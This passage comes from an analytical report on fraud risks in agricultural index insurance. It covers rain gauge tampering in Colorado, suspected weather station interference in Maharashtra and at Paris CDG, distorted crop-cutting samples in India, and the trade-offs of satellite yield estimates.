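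Evidence from elsewhere in the Philippines is mixed. In *Moral hazard and adverse selection effects of cost-of-production crop insurance*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2021) judged the effect of moral hazard on yields ambiguous but found adverse selection into policies that covered only weather losses.

### Later trials and automated assessment

A larger trial in Kenya, reported in *See It Grow* (Kramer, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025), gave farmers more time to learn. It randomly assigned 191 villages to free picture-based cover, free weather-index cover or neither. After three seasons of free cover, farmers could buy a policy in 2022. In the villages with picture cover, 29 to 35 percent bought one, depending on the subsidy, compared with 18 to 21 percent in the villages with weather cover. *What Works to Strengthen Climate Resilience for Smallholder Farmers?* (Innovations for Poverty Action,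 2026) adds that picture cover raised the share of farmers who trusted the product by 15.6 percentage points.

Among farmers who bought a policy, 73 percent of those with picture cover used fertiliser, against 90 percent of those with weather cover. This could be moral hazard, because picture cover pays for a poor crop whatever the weather. It could also reflect who bought each policy, since picture cover attracted more farmers from dry areas, where people use less fertiliser anyway. When Kramer and colleagues corrected for such differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

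That correction is fragile. It relies on the random subsidies to separate the decision to insure from the decision to use fertiliser, but a higher subsidy raised purchases by only about three to six percentage points. It also assumes a particular distribution for unmeasured traits. The 90 percent figure comes from only about 60 insured farmers, judging by the sample size and take-up. The final survey took place after farmers had applied fertiliser and before the season's claims, so the trial does not test whether they later neglected the crop or faked damage.

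The Kenyan scheme also changed who takes the pictures. Fewer than a third of farmers owned a smartphone, so the organisers gave one to a "champion farmer" in each village, who photographed the fields of about 20 others. Champions don't receive these farmers' payouts, which removes the most direct motive for faking. But they live among the farmers and sell them insurance and seed, so they may not want to send in pictures that would get a neighbour's claim rejected. A corrupt champion could also falsify the records of all 20 or so farmers, rather than just one.

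In a later randomised trial in Haryana, only about 22 percent of eligible farmers agreed to send pictures, even in return for free insurance or cash, according to a summary by 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations. The trial found little or no effect on input use, so it gives no sign of widespread neglect. But payouts were few and came late, so farmers had little reason to neglect a crop to get one.

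According to Kramer and colleagues, insurers have since begun to replace the experts with image models because they now have enough labelled pictures to train them. This makes assessment cheaper but also changes the incentives, because a model repeats the same mistake whenever the same pattern appears, whereas three experts may disagree about a doubtful picture. A champion who handles many fields could learn which shadows or bare patches the model misclassifies as damage. Human experts assessed the pictures in both the first Indian trial and the Kenyan one, so neither trial tested how easily people could fool a model.

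### Edited and generated pictures

The trials also predate cheap, convincing image editing by AI. The first Indian pictures date from 2016–17, and the Kenyan trial ended in 2022. The protocol's designers mainly had to guard against real photographs of the wrong thing, but someone can now photograph the right field and use software to make the wheat look flattened. This makes the low rate of visible damage in the Indian trial a poor guide to what farmers or agents could do now. Innovations for Poverty Action's 2026 brief on the Kenyan programme covers take-up and trust but gives no figures on tampering.

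Such a picture would pass several of the checks. An edit can leave the trees and buildings where they were, so the picture still matches the overlay. The location tag would be correct because the farmer did stand in the field, but it doesn't show whether the image was altered. Taking the picture inside the app helps if the app uploads it at once and refuses files from elsewhere, but someone could still modify the app or point the camera at an edited picture on a screen.

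The repeated pictures are harder to fake because the damage has to look consistent from one to the next. The earlier the supposed damage starts, the more pictures a farmer has to alter. With three pictures a week over a 20-week season, faking a pest attack from the tenth week would mean altering about 30 of the 60, while faking a hailstorm two weeks before harvest would mean altering only six. The series also protects against fraud only if farmers send it. Faults in the app kept the Indian farmers from uploading as many pictures as the researchers had asked for, and the experts assessed some plots with as few as two.

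An insurer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the phone. Hail, heavy rain and heat usually affect neighbouring fields too, so a single ruined plot among healthy ones is worth inspecting in person. Comparing neighbouring plots works less well for pests, which can be local, and it fails if one champion alters the pictures for a whole village.

In the Indian trial, Ceballos and colleagues found that damage estimates from the pictures were strongly correlated with yields weighed in sample harvests. Insurers could use this comparison more generally to check for manipulation, by weighing the harvest on a small random sample of plots each season, with little warning, and seeing whether the correlation holds. If many people began to submit altered pictures, the estimated damage would rise while the weighed yields stayed the same.

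## Audits and police cases: weather instruments tampered with for money

The evidence on falsified weather readings comes from auditors, prosecutors and police, not from experiments. Because it covers only discovered tampering, it can't show how common tampering is, but it records what people did to the instruments, what they earned, and how others found out. The fullest record comes from the dry plains of Colorado and Kansas.

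### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

In a 2019 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General examined insurance for annually planted forage, which uses a rainfall index like the pasture plan's. In two of the three states reviewed, 12 gauges recorded substantially inaccurate rainfall in crop years 2016 and 2017. NOAA found evidence of tampering at 11 of them. The twelfth was apparently a gauge that recorded no rain for eight months while nearby gauges did, and the auditors left open whether anyone had interfered with it. In one state, which later accounts identify as Colorado, producers were overpaid by at least $8.52 million for crop year 2017. Three producers received about $3.54 million of that.

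These gauges are easy to falsify because of how they measure rain. The Colorado Sun, which reconstructed the story from court filings and interviews, explains that rain runs through a funnel into a tiny bucket. Each hundredth of an inch tips the bucket, which closes a circuit and sends a signal. If someone plugs the funnel or cuts the wire, the gauge sends no signal, just as on a dry day. Tampering therefore looks like dry weather in the record unless someone compares the gauge with another source.

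Two ranchers near Springfield, Colorado, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, ran the scheme with Jagers's son Trey and Esch's farmhand, Mark Fox. Esch filled funnels with silicone, cut wires and tipped over collecting buckets. Jagers covered a gauge at Lamar with a metal disc from a farm implement, Trey Jagers used cake pans, and Fox punched holes in the collectors. Each cell's index draws on several stations, so the group had to tamper with gauges over a wide area. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers*, based on interviews with prosecutors and investigators, counts at least 16 damaged or manipulated stations. The audit did not review Kansas, so its lower figure leaves out that state.

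The tampering cost little compared with the insurance payments. The indictment in *United States of America v. Mark Desmond Fox* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2023) lists three cheques from Esch to Fox for tampering, totalling $2,500, and six insurance cheques that Esch deposited in June 2017, totalling $2.95 million. Fox died before trial and the court dismissed his case, but Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty to their part in the conspiracy.

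The scheme needed little money up front, because farmers pay only about half of the premium for this kind of cover and don't owe it until the season ends. It also needed accomplices, who could later demand more money. Fox threatened to expose the scheme, and according to The Colorado Sun, Esch paid $59,000 towards his bail on three occasions and another $18,000 in cash. At one point Fox asked for $21 million. The manipulation cost of a scheme spread over many gauges therefore includes payments to keep accomplices quiet, which can keep rising after the tampering has stopped.

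### Warnings that did not stop the payments

The dates in the audit, the indictment and the newspaper's account show that several people knew of damaged gauges before the largest payments went out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-to-late 2015 | Earliest tampering, according to NOAA officials |
| December 2016 | An outside company tells the Risk Management Agency that gauges show signs of tampering |
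| 1 January 2017 | A maintenance crew finds cut wires at Syracuse, Kansas |
| Early 2017 | USDA investigators visit the weather service's office in Pueblo, Colorado |
| March and April 2017 | Technicians find punched holes, silicone plugs and a cake pan |
| 23 to 28 June 2017 | Esch and Jagers deposit eight insurance cheques worth $3.08 million |

All nine insurance cheques in the indictment, including one from February 2017, came after the company's warning. The warning gave agency officials a reason to check half a year before the largest cheques, but they told the auditors that they didn't realise anyone had tampered with the gauges until producers had received their payments for 2016 and 2017.

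The auditors explained that the agency had no way to identify suspicious readings before they triggered payments. Outsiders had reported every instance of tampering that the auditors reviewed. The information that would have exposed the scheme was split between organisations. Weather service staff in Pueblo saw storms on radar pass over gauges that recorded nothing, and they sent technicians to repair the damage. But Jennifer Stark, who ran that office, told The Colorado Sun that she and her staff didn't suspect people at first. The Risk Management Agency had the payment data but didn't maintain the gauges. Private insurers paid on the published index, and the government reinsured part of their losses, which weakened their incentive to question the index.

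In March 2017, Trey Jagers, one of the conspirators, put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge. When he returned after the storm to collect it, the pan was gone. He later told investigators that he presumed someone had noticed the tampering. His father and Esch still received their money three months later.

### Recovering the money

The inspector general recommended that the agency recover the $8.52 million. The agency refused because the policy stated that a published index is conclusively presumed accurate and will not change. To recover the overpayments through the policy, the agency would have had to revise the index for everyone in the affected cells, including people who had done nothing wrong. The agency expected to lose if policyholders sued, and the inspector general accepted that position.

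The 2021 pasture policy's one-year window for corrections would not have helped either, because the audit appeared two years after the June 2017 cheques.

Prosecutors could pursue the ranchers for fraud without revising any index. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, an early 2024 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reports the outcome. Esch and Jagers agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil allegations, and the criminal court ordered them to pay $3.1 million in restitution. The court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six. Trey Jagers, whom the court sentenced separately, got three years' probation and had to repay $11,000.

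Prosecutors put the false claims at $3.13 million, so the two ranchers paid back roughly what they had taken and about $3.5 million more. By the audit inequality given earlier, payments of that size deter cheating only if the chance of having to make them is at least 47 percent. Prison, legal costs and disgrace lower the chance required, but the ranchers paid nearly seven years after the fraud, and only after a long investigation.

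The recovery was also incomplete in ways that the $6.6 million total does not show. Much of the $8.52 million went to other policyholders, who kept it. According to the civil settlement, as quoted by AgWeb, the tampering affected payments to other people and businesses affiliated with Esch and Jagers, and both men knew that these affiliates held such policies. It is unclear from that wording whether the affiliates knew about the tampering. Fox claimed that the fraud went back to at least 2010 and continued after he left in 2017, but he is a poor witness because he was extorting Esch and, according to one prosecutor, mixed truth with falsehoods. Prosecutors looked into other years but ran into time limits on bringing charges.

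Fox nevertheless became the official whistleblower. US law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims and keep a share of the money recovered. Fox's estate received about $500,000, roughly 200 times the total of the cheques for tampering listed in his indictment. The investigation was under way by early 2017, almost four years before he sued, so the reward didn't start it. But the reward did give an accomplice a reason to talk, and that reason grew with the size of the fraud.

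### Controls since 2019

By the time the audit came out, NOAA's Climate Prediction Center had introduced a quality-control process and was sending reports on it to the Risk Management Agency. Officials told the USDA Office of Inspector General that either agency, an automated check or an outsider can flag a gauge, and that NOAA then drops it from the data until someone has investigated and cleared it. The two agencies also planned to sign a memorandum by August 2020 defining their responsibilities.

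Dropping a blocked gauge from the index removes most of the gain from blocking it. Suppose four gauges would read 70, 80, 90 and 100, the index is their average, and the trigger is 90. The true index is 85, which pays 5.6 percent of the insured amount. If someone blocks the wettest gauge so that it reads zero, the index falls to 60 and the payment rises to 33.3 percent. Dropping that gauge brings the index to 80 and the payment to 11.1 percent. This is still more than the true payment because the remaining gauges are the drier ones.

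The check has to catch tampering before the index is published, because the index is so hard to change afterwards. Comparing a gauge with its neighbours also depends on the neighbouring gauges not having been tampered with. According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, members of the group tampered with gauges at Ordway, Syracuse, Coolidge and Springfield on 28 and 29 March 2017. If most gauges in an area read zero, they agree, and the gauge that still works looks like the faulty one. Radar was a better check because the ranchers couldn't reach it.

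There appears to be no public evaluation of how many false readings the new process catches, or how often it removes a working gauge. The indirect evidence is weak. The Colorado Sun reported in 2024 that weather service crews had not recently found silicone plugs or pie tins. The Risk Management Agency told the newspaper that its review of 2022 payments had found no fraud-related errors. But a review that compares each payment with the published index would miss tampering, because the payment would match the false index.

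The 2019 process belonged to the Climate Prediction Center, but the pasture plan switches to another NOAA office's data for 2027, so its protection will depend on that office's checks. Staff discussed putting a fence around the Springfield gauge, but physically protecting hundreds of scattered stations is impractical.

### Ice, false rain and cameras in Maharashtra

Several suspected cases in the Indian state of Maharashtra involve false readings of cold or rain rather than drought. India's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme pays fruit and vegetable growers according to readings from automatic weather stations. The private forecasting company Skymet maintains the stations in partnership with the state.

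Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reports three cases from Jalgaon district in 2019 in which someone placed blocks of ice on radiation sensors to make the weather station record a lower temperature, presumably to trigger a payment for cold weather. In a later case in Ahmednagar district, a gauge recorded medium to heavy rain from 28 August to 2 September, although the station's other instruments recorded conditions in which such rain was unlikely. Agriculture officials concluded that someone had tampered with the gauge to reach the trigger for excess rainfall, and police opened a case. The newspaper reports no convictions, so these remain suspicions, and it doesn't say whether insurers had paid any of the claims.

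The Ahmednagar comparison used instruments at a single station, so it didn't need data from a neighbouring one. Heavy rain usually comes with humid air and thick cloud, and pouring water into a gauge produces neither. To pass this check, a cheat would have to falsify several readings consistently. But the instruments stand together, so anyone who can reach the gauge can probably reach the others.

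The state's agriculture department responded by planning nearly 2,092 surveillance cameras at the stations. A company had also offered to help watch them with AI. Whether the state installed the cameras is unclear, and no results from them appear to be public. Cameras could identify a visitor with a block of ice, but only if someone reviewed the pictures or had a suspicious reading to investigate.

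Smita Wagh, the member of parliament for Jalgaon, later told the national parliament that only 86 of the district's 110 revenue circles (local administrative areas) had a working automatic station, and that the other 24, which were newly created, had none (*Regarding need to ensure establishment of Automatic Weather Stations*). Claims from a circle without a station presumably rely on readings from farther away, which adds to basis risk. Fewer stations also leave officials with fewer readings to compare.

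Cameras would not stop someone from changing data after the instrument has recorded them. That may have happened in Churu, a district of Rajasthan, where false weather data worked against the farmers. According to Down To Earth's *Private weather forecasting agencies are prone to fudging data*, farmers had copied readings from a weather company's station, which stored them for 24 hours, and checked the insurer's figures against them. The insurer, ICICI Lombard, eventually paid the farmers 2.5 billion rupees. Nobody investigated how the data became false or who was responsible, so the case doesn't establish that the insurer or its contractor falsified them.

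ICICI Lombard then changed its weather supplier to Skymet, whose stations displayed the current reading but stored no history, so farmers could no longer keep their own record for comparison. An insurer gains from a false reading that prevents a payment, just as a farmer gains from one that triggers it, so a check that only the insurer can perform does not protect farmers.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport

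In April 2026, someone appears to have tampered with a thermometer at Paris's largest airport to win bets. The people who profited were gamblers rather than insured parties, and their winnings came from other gamblers. The case matters for index insurance because the bets, like index insurance policies, paid out automatically based on the reading of a public instrument.

On Polymarket, an online prediction market, people could trade contracts that paid according to the day's highest temperature in Paris. Polymarket took that temperature from a single sensor run by the French weather service, Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports sudden rises of 4°C on the evening of 6 April and 5°C on the evening of 15 April. On the second evening, the air had been cooling from an afternoon high of 18.8°C when the reading jumped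 from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

One trader bet $119 that the temperature would exceed 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, or 180 times the stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Reports of the total winnings differ. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* puts them at $34,000, or about €29,000, for both evenings. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, attributes almost €30,000 to 6 April alone, which looks like the combined figure.

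The contract made the sensor unusually easy to exploit because it paid based on the day's maximum temperature. Making a thermometer read 5°C too high for 12 minutes raises the day's average by only about 0.04°C, but it can set the day's maximum. By contrast, an American rainfall policy pays based on total rainfall over two months, so the Colorado group had to keep gauges from recording rain during many storms.

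Readings from other instruments quickly exposed the spike. An analysis by the French data firm Bubblemaps, cited by NPR, found that no other station in the area had recorded it. The airport's own humidity reading also plunged at about the same time, as expected if someone warmed the air around the instruments without adding moisture. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist and head of the weather firm HD Rain, was among those who reported the data to Météo-France. Amateur forecasters and Polymarket traders had also noticed the unusual readings.

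Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police. In a statement quoted by the cryptocurrency news outlet DL News, the agency referred to physical findings on one instrument and an analysis of sensor data. CNN (2026) reported that the exact cause was unconfirmed. Popular accounts blame a hair dryer, which the agency's statement doesn't mention.

From 19 April, Polymarket settled its Paris contracts using a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. Mealha reports that Polymarket didn't cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers. Each payout still depended on one thermometer, whereas requiring two stations to agree would have forced a cheat to heat both.

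The police investigation expanded on 4 May, when the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an inquiry and gave it to a national police office for computer crime, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). This statement by the French gambling regulator, dated 17 July, names no suspect and mentions no arrest. According to the statement, Polymarket had no system for verifying the identity of its French and European users, which makes it harder to connect a winning account to a person at the airport. On 16 July, the regulator ordered internet providers to block the site on the ground that it promoted illegal gambling.

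Hallali was watching the sensor because his firm certifies weather-index policies for clients at the airport. Someone who heats a thermometer to win a bet could also trigger a payout on a stranger's policy, or prevent one. An insurer that counts only its own contracts will therefore underestimate the reward for tampering with a public instrument. Tampering can also endanger flights, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings.

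### Who noticed, and who got the money back

| | Colorado and Kansas | Maharashtra | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained or stood to gain | Insured ranchers and other policyholders in the same cells | Insured growers, officials suspect | Gamblers |
| Who noticed | An outside company, weather staff and USDA investigators | Agriculture officials, in the Ahmednagar case | A meteorologist, amateur forecasters and other gamblers |
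| Time until someone noticed | About a year or more | Not reported | Two weeks at most |
| Money recovered | $6.6 million from two ranchers, including penalties | None reported | None reported |

Much of the difference in speed is probably due to who loses from a false reading. In a betting market, every winner has a counterparty, and the losers on 15 April could look up the same sensor data within minutes. In index insurance, all policyholders in a cell gain from a false drought reading. The losers are an insurer and a government far from the gauge, so nobody nearby has a financial reason to complain. In Churu, the false data denied farmers their payments, and the farmers checked the data themselves.

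The money in Paris wasn't recovered despite early detection, because Polymarket treated its settled contracts as final, much as the American agency treated its published index. Recovering money from the ranchers depended on identifying who had tampered with the instruments and proving what they did. This was possible in Colorado partly because an accomplice talked and the insurers already knew the names of everyone they had paid.

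These cases probably overrepresent crude tampering. The Colorado group left silicone and cake pans at the gauges, and the Paris spike was too sharp to be weather. Someone who partly blocked a gauge's funnel could be much harder to find. If every gauge in a cell recorded 15 percent less rain than fell, a normal season would show an index of 85. With a trigger of 90 and $300,000 insured, the policyholder would collect $16,667, and the season would look only slightly dry.

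The small number of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Stark told The Colorado Sun that she had never seen another case in 31 years at the weather service. But her staff had been repairing cut wires and plugged funnels, and did not suspect sabotage until crop insurance investigators contacted them.

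## Records of working insurance schemes: yield samples, satellites and choice of terms

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), bases payments for widespread crop losses on yields that people weigh by hand, so a payment can be wrong even if no one tampers with an instrument. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), the scheme has paid more than 2.06 trillion rupees in claims since 2016, and by late August 2026 it covered 24.1 million farmers for that year's kharif (summer) season. Farmers pay at most 2 percent of the insured sum for summer food crops, and the central and state governments pay the rest of the premium.

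### How a few sacks set a village's payout

As in the American plan, the payment is the shortfall in yield below a threshold, divided by the threshold and multiplied by the sum insured. Everyone who insures the same crop in an insurance unit, usually a village or a group of villages under one council, is paid at the same rate. The actual yield comes from that season's crop-cutting experiments and the threshold from earlier ones. The threshold is the average yield of the best five of the last seven years, multiplied by an indemnity level such as 90 percent (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2022).

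*Claiming crisis*, by the anthropologist van de Meerendonk (2024), describes the official procedure in Maharashtra, where each village needs four crop-cutting experiments for each major crop. The statistics department picks a plot at random, and a phone app picks a random spot within it. At harvest, a government officer and an adjuster working for the insurer mark out a square with sides of five or ten metres. They have the crop cut, weigh it, and upload the location and at least four photographs.

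Small weighing errors have large effects. A ten-metre square is a hundredth of a hectare, so each kilogram in the sack represents 100 kilograms per hectare. Leaving one kilogram out of one of the four sacks lowers the village's recorded yield by 25 kilograms per hectare. If the threshold is 900 kilograms per hectare, the sum insured is 42,000 rupees per hectare, and the average is already below the threshold, the missing kilogram adds about 1,170 rupees to the payment on each hectare, or about 583,000 rupees in a village with 500 insured hectares.

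Farmers gain when a crop-cutting experiment records a low yield, and insurers gain when it records a high one. The Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad's *Performance Evaluation of Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY)* (2018) found that field workers sometimes sided with insurers, as in parts of Karnataka, and sometimes with farmers, as in parts of Gujarat. Its case studies don't show how often either happened. The evaluation estimated that the scheme needed 1.5 to 2 million experiments a season, far more than insurers could send staff to watch, and found that workers often completed them only on paper.

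### What the phone app recorded

The app was supposed to prevent this by requiring proof of a visit to the plot. Van de Meerendonk went along on several experiments in Beed district and saw how people met this requirement. At one soybean plot, the farmer had already cut the crop. Bystanders told his son to gather the poorer plants, and the adjuster, Ramesh, didn't intervene because farmers had recently surrounded and threatened other insurance workers. The son then posed with a sickle as if the beans were still standing.

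In a cotton field, Ramesh and the farmer agreed on a likely yield of 8 kilograms for the sampled area. They filled a sack with cotton that workers had already picked, stopped when the scale showed 7.9 kilograms and photographed it. Ramesh defended this as a fair estimate that spared the farmer hours of labour. He may have been right about the yield, but an upload showing 5 kilograms would have looked just as valid, because the app recorded a place and a weight without showing where the cotton came from.

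A colleague, Suresh, followed the rules more strictly and left blanks where he could not measure. Ramesh, his senior, reprimanded him for it. A system that accepts only complete records gives its workers a reason to invent the missing parts, even if they have no stake in the payout.

These are observations of a few people in one district. National figures come from the general crop survey, which uses the same method but isn't limited to insurance. Down To Earth's *Are India's official agricultural estimates correct* reports the National Statistical Office's finding that only 72 percent of experiments in 2023–24 followed the prescribed procedure. Untrained staff carried out 41 percent of the experiments in Jharkhand and 40 percent in Uttar Pradesh. Such lapses make cheating harder to recognise because irregular samples are common, but they are not evidence of cheating.

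### Disputes over the yield

An insurer that doubts the yield data has seven days to object, according to a government answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). A state committee then has seven days to resolve the objection, and state and national technical committees can hear it afterwards.

In one such case, Kshema General Insurance contested samples of wheat and other winter crops from 231 insurance units in Haryana in the 2023–24 season, saying that officials had broken protocol and that images and technical analysis proved it. According to The Tribune's *Insurance company told to settle claims for 2023-24 rabi crop losses*, the state replied that the insurer's own representatives had witnessed almost all the disputed experiments and raised no objection until they saw the yields. The central committee dismissed the appeal in 2025, which left the insurer owing about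 855 million rupees. The committee found the evidence late and incomplete, and noted that the insurer had admitted in its analysis that its models could miss local losses. The ruling shows that the insurer failed to prove its case, but not that the samples were sound.

In another Haryana dispute, farmers protested, alleging that a state committee had wrongly discarded the crop cuts and settled claims on a "technical yield", according to The Tribune's *Crop insurance row*. A second measurement is a useful check, but it creates an opportunity for manipulation if someone can choose between the two after seeing both. Suppose the crop cuts show 800 kilograms, the satellite shows 900, and the threshold is 900. Farmers then receive 11 percent of the insured sum if the crop cuts are used and nothing if the satellite figure is used.

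Insurers' staff can falsify records too. Rajasthan's agriculture minister told the state assembly in February 2026 that an insurer's surveyor had signed loss forms on behalf of farmers and officials. Asia Insurance Post reports the allegation that about 32,000 of the 170,000 forms examined recorded no damage where real losses were 50 to 70 percent, which cost farmers about 1.28 billion rupees. ThePrint's *SOG to probe crop insurance irregularities in state* (2026) reported that the minister had promised a police investigation, so these remain allegations.

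### False yields lower later payments

A false yield also enters the seven-year record that sets future thresholds. The effect depends on how often people cheat, because the formula ignores the two worst years. Suppose a village harvests 1,000 kilograms per hectare every year, but officials report 750 kilograms in some years. The indemnity level is 90 percent and the sum insured is 42,000 rupees per hectare.

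| False reports in the last seven years | Threshold yield (kg) | Payment for another report of 750 kg (rupees per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 900 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 855 | 5,158 |
| 4 | 810 | 3,111 |
| 5 | 765 | 824 |
| 6 or 7 | 720 or 675 | 0 |

A village can cheat in two years out of seven without later consequences, but cheating nearly every year destroys its cover. The insurance then pays nothing even when a real drought cuts the harvest to 750 kilograms. Farmers who had no part in the false reports lose their protection too.

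Something like this may have happened in Madhya Pradesh. Mahaur and Khurana (2026) interviewed about 50 farmers in three districts, along with officials and insurers, for *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, a study for the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi research organisation. Large soybean growers complained that payouts had shrunk since the state replaced crop cuts with satellite estimates. Insurers blamed years of under-reported yields, which had lowered the thresholds. In Mahaur and Khurana's hypothetical example, a farmer who harvests 750 kilograms receives 10,468 rupees per hectare if past yields were reported honestly, but only 677 if they were under-reported.

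Insurers have an interest in that explanation, but small farmers also said that big farmers had used their ties to local officials to get generous claims. District officials agreed and added that some farmers overstate their output for a separate state scheme that compensates them for low market prices. Nobody has an independent record of the old harvests, so the size of the distortion is unknown. State officials said that recent seasons had been relatively good, which would lower payouts even with perfect data.

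### Satellite estimates and the trade-off with basis risk

The central government introduced the satellite system, YES-TECH, in 2023. States choose among five types of model. For summer crops, Madhya Pradesh uses a machine-learning model that finds patterns linking past yields to satellite images, weather and soil. For winter wheat, it uses a "semi-physical" model, which calculates growth from the sunlight the crop absorbs and needs no historical yields.

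Most states blend the satellite estimate with crop cuts. Mahaur and Khurana list five that give the satellite a weight of 30 percent and three that give it 40 percent, while Madhya Pradesh relies on it entirely. The Press Information Bureau's figure of up to 50 percent in certain states apparently excludes Madhya Pradesh. The weight determines how much an error in the satellite estimate or the crop cuts changes the payment. Insurers' remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that the satellite estimates could be off by 20 to 30 percent. The table assumes a 20 percent error and a true yield of 1,000 kilograms per hectare.

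| Weight on satellite | Error from under-reporting the crop cuts by 100 kg | Error from a satellite estimate 20% off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 kg | 0 kg |
| 30% | 70 kg | 60 kg |
| 50% | 50 kg | 100 kg |
| 100% | 0 kg | 200 kg |

Relying entirely on the satellite removes the reward for underweight crop-cut samples but creates basis risk. With a threshold of 900 kilograms, an estimate 20 percent too low turns a normal harvest of 1,000 into a payout of 4,667 rupees per hectare. An estimate 20 percent too high means that a farmer with a failed harvest of 750 receives nothing instead of 7,000 rupees. The best weight to give the satellite estimate depends on how badly people distort the crop cuts, which will differ between a village with one dominant landowner and a village without one.

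Some of the satellite's errors are systematic. Farmers and a local agricultural officer described soybean that looked lush but had empty pods. A model that relies on greenness will overestimate the yield of such a crop everywhere, so averaging over a larger area doesn't help. The method suits wheat and paddy better because their leaf growth tracks the final yield more closely. Many farmers who grew them were satisfied, and they also valued being paid on time after years of late settlements under the old system.

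Another problem is that the machine-learning model was trained on the same manipulated crop cuts. This can make payments more accurate for a while. If all past reports were 20 percent too low, both the threshold and the model's estimates will be 20 percent too low, and the errors cancel because the claim formula uses their ratio. A more accurate model would then make payments too low. If the true threshold is 900 kilograms and the true yield is 675, the farmer should get 25 percent of the insured sum, but an accurate estimate set against the depressed threshold of 720 pays only 6 percent.

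The threshold recovers after five normal seasons with honest figures, because those seasons become the best five of seven. Mahaur and Khurana suggest using an "ideal yield" as the benchmark until then. That would stop old false reports from lowering new payments, but farmers and insurers would both have reason to lobby over the number chosen.

A model that learns from its own estimates can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. It is therefore doubtful that the state's model will improve, as officials expect, as it trains on satellite-based yields instead of the old crop cuts. Similarly, the aid programme in the earlier theory would have found no error when it fitted a gamed input to itself. The state does collect field observations at about 131,000 points, but they cover things like crop height, foliage and soil moisture, and a district official complained that staff sometimes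 treat the visits as a target to meet. Checking whether the model is right about soybean yields still requires weighing the crop.

Checks by the National Remote Sensing Centre and comparisons with insurers' own models can catch ordinary mistakes. Mahaur and Khurana describe no test of whether a farmer or field agent could deliberately shift the estimate. One way to do so would be to tamper with the weather data. The government is expanding WINDS, a network of automatic weather stations and rain gauges that supplies data for both weather insurance and the satellite yield models. More stations should reduce basis risk, but a single tampered gauge could now affect two kinds of policy. The Press Information Bureau gives no accuracy results for either system.

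Better yield estimates do not prevent insurance policies from being issued improperly. In May 2026, Rajasthan's agriculture minister halted about 90 million rupees in claims on policies in the names of 162 people. He alleged that many of them owned no land where they had insured it. According to Lokmat Times' *Rajasthan* (2026), he also described an earlier case involving groundnuts that nobody had sown. The government's main defence is to match applications with digital land records. This matching now covers about 85 percent of the insured area in ten states, including Rajasthan, but the policies in question were still issued.

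### Pasture seen from space

Livestock insurance in East Africa goes further than YES-TECH because it uses no yield record that anyone could falsify. The International Livestock Research Institute and its partners launched it in northern Kenya in 2010 and in southern Ethiopia in 2012. Satellites measure how green the rangeland is by comparing red light, which living leaves absorb, with near-infrared light, which they reflect. The first Kenyan contracts converted greenness into a predicted livestock death rate and paid when that rate passed 15 percent. Later contracts pay when forage is scarce, so that herders can buy fodder before their animals die.

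A herder can't tamper with the satellite, and anyone can download the images and repeat the calculation. Herders can change the pasture by grazing it bare, but one herd makes little difference. An area of 1,000 square kilometres contains 16,000 pixels, each 250 metres across. Stripping ten of them completely would lower the area's average greenness by less than 0.1 percent, and the herder would lose the grass. Many herds together could lower it more, but their own animals would starve.

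The drawback of this security is that payouts match individual losses poorly. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016), in *Index Insurance Quality and Basis Risk*, followed households in northern Kenya for four years. Insurance removed about 63 percent of the risk from heavy losses that whole areas shared. But many losses, such as those from disease or accidents, affected only one household, so policyholders still bore 69 percent of their original risk on average.

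A secure index also does not stop herders from choosing when to buy, since they can see the state of the pasture before sales close. In *How Basis Risk and Spatiotemporal Adverse Selection Influence Demand for Index Insurance* (2018), the same three researchers found that such selection, across both places and seasons, was a major factor in demand. Insurers can reduce it by closing sales earlier or by adjusting the price to current conditions.

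Neural networks offer a way to reduce basis risk without measuring each farm. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Weather Risk with a Neural Network-Based Index Insurance*, trained a network to turn many weather variables into a payout for corn growers, and found that it reduced basis risk compared with simpler contracts. Their method treats the weather data as given, so it doesn't test how a false reading would affect the payout. That would be easy to test on a computer by changing one station's data by a plausible amount and measuring the change in payment. A network that responds sharply to a single station may be a bad contract even if it fits past losses well.

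### Choosing terms in the American rainfall plans

In the United States, some of the largest gains came from terms that the rules allowed. The annual forage plan based the insured value of an acre on a statewide figure for hay, which combined irrigated and dry land. Irrigated land grows far more hay, so owners of dry land could insure harvests that their land could never produce. In 2014, the USDA Office of Inspector General had warned about the same problem in the sister plan for pasture. The Risk Management Agency introduced separate irrigated and dry values for the pasture plan in western states in 2016, but let the forage plan expand to Colorado and New Mexico without fixing the flaw.

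The productivity factor made the problem worse. It is meant to let owners of unusually fertile land insure it for more, but the choice did not have to match the soil. One producer chose 150 percent, which insured the land as if it could yield 2.625 tons an acre, although its maximum in soil records was 0.6 tons. The policy covered $478.06 an acre, but the auditors calculated that the base value should have been $120.40. With 90 percent coverage, the policy would have paid more than that base value if the rainfall index fell below about 67.

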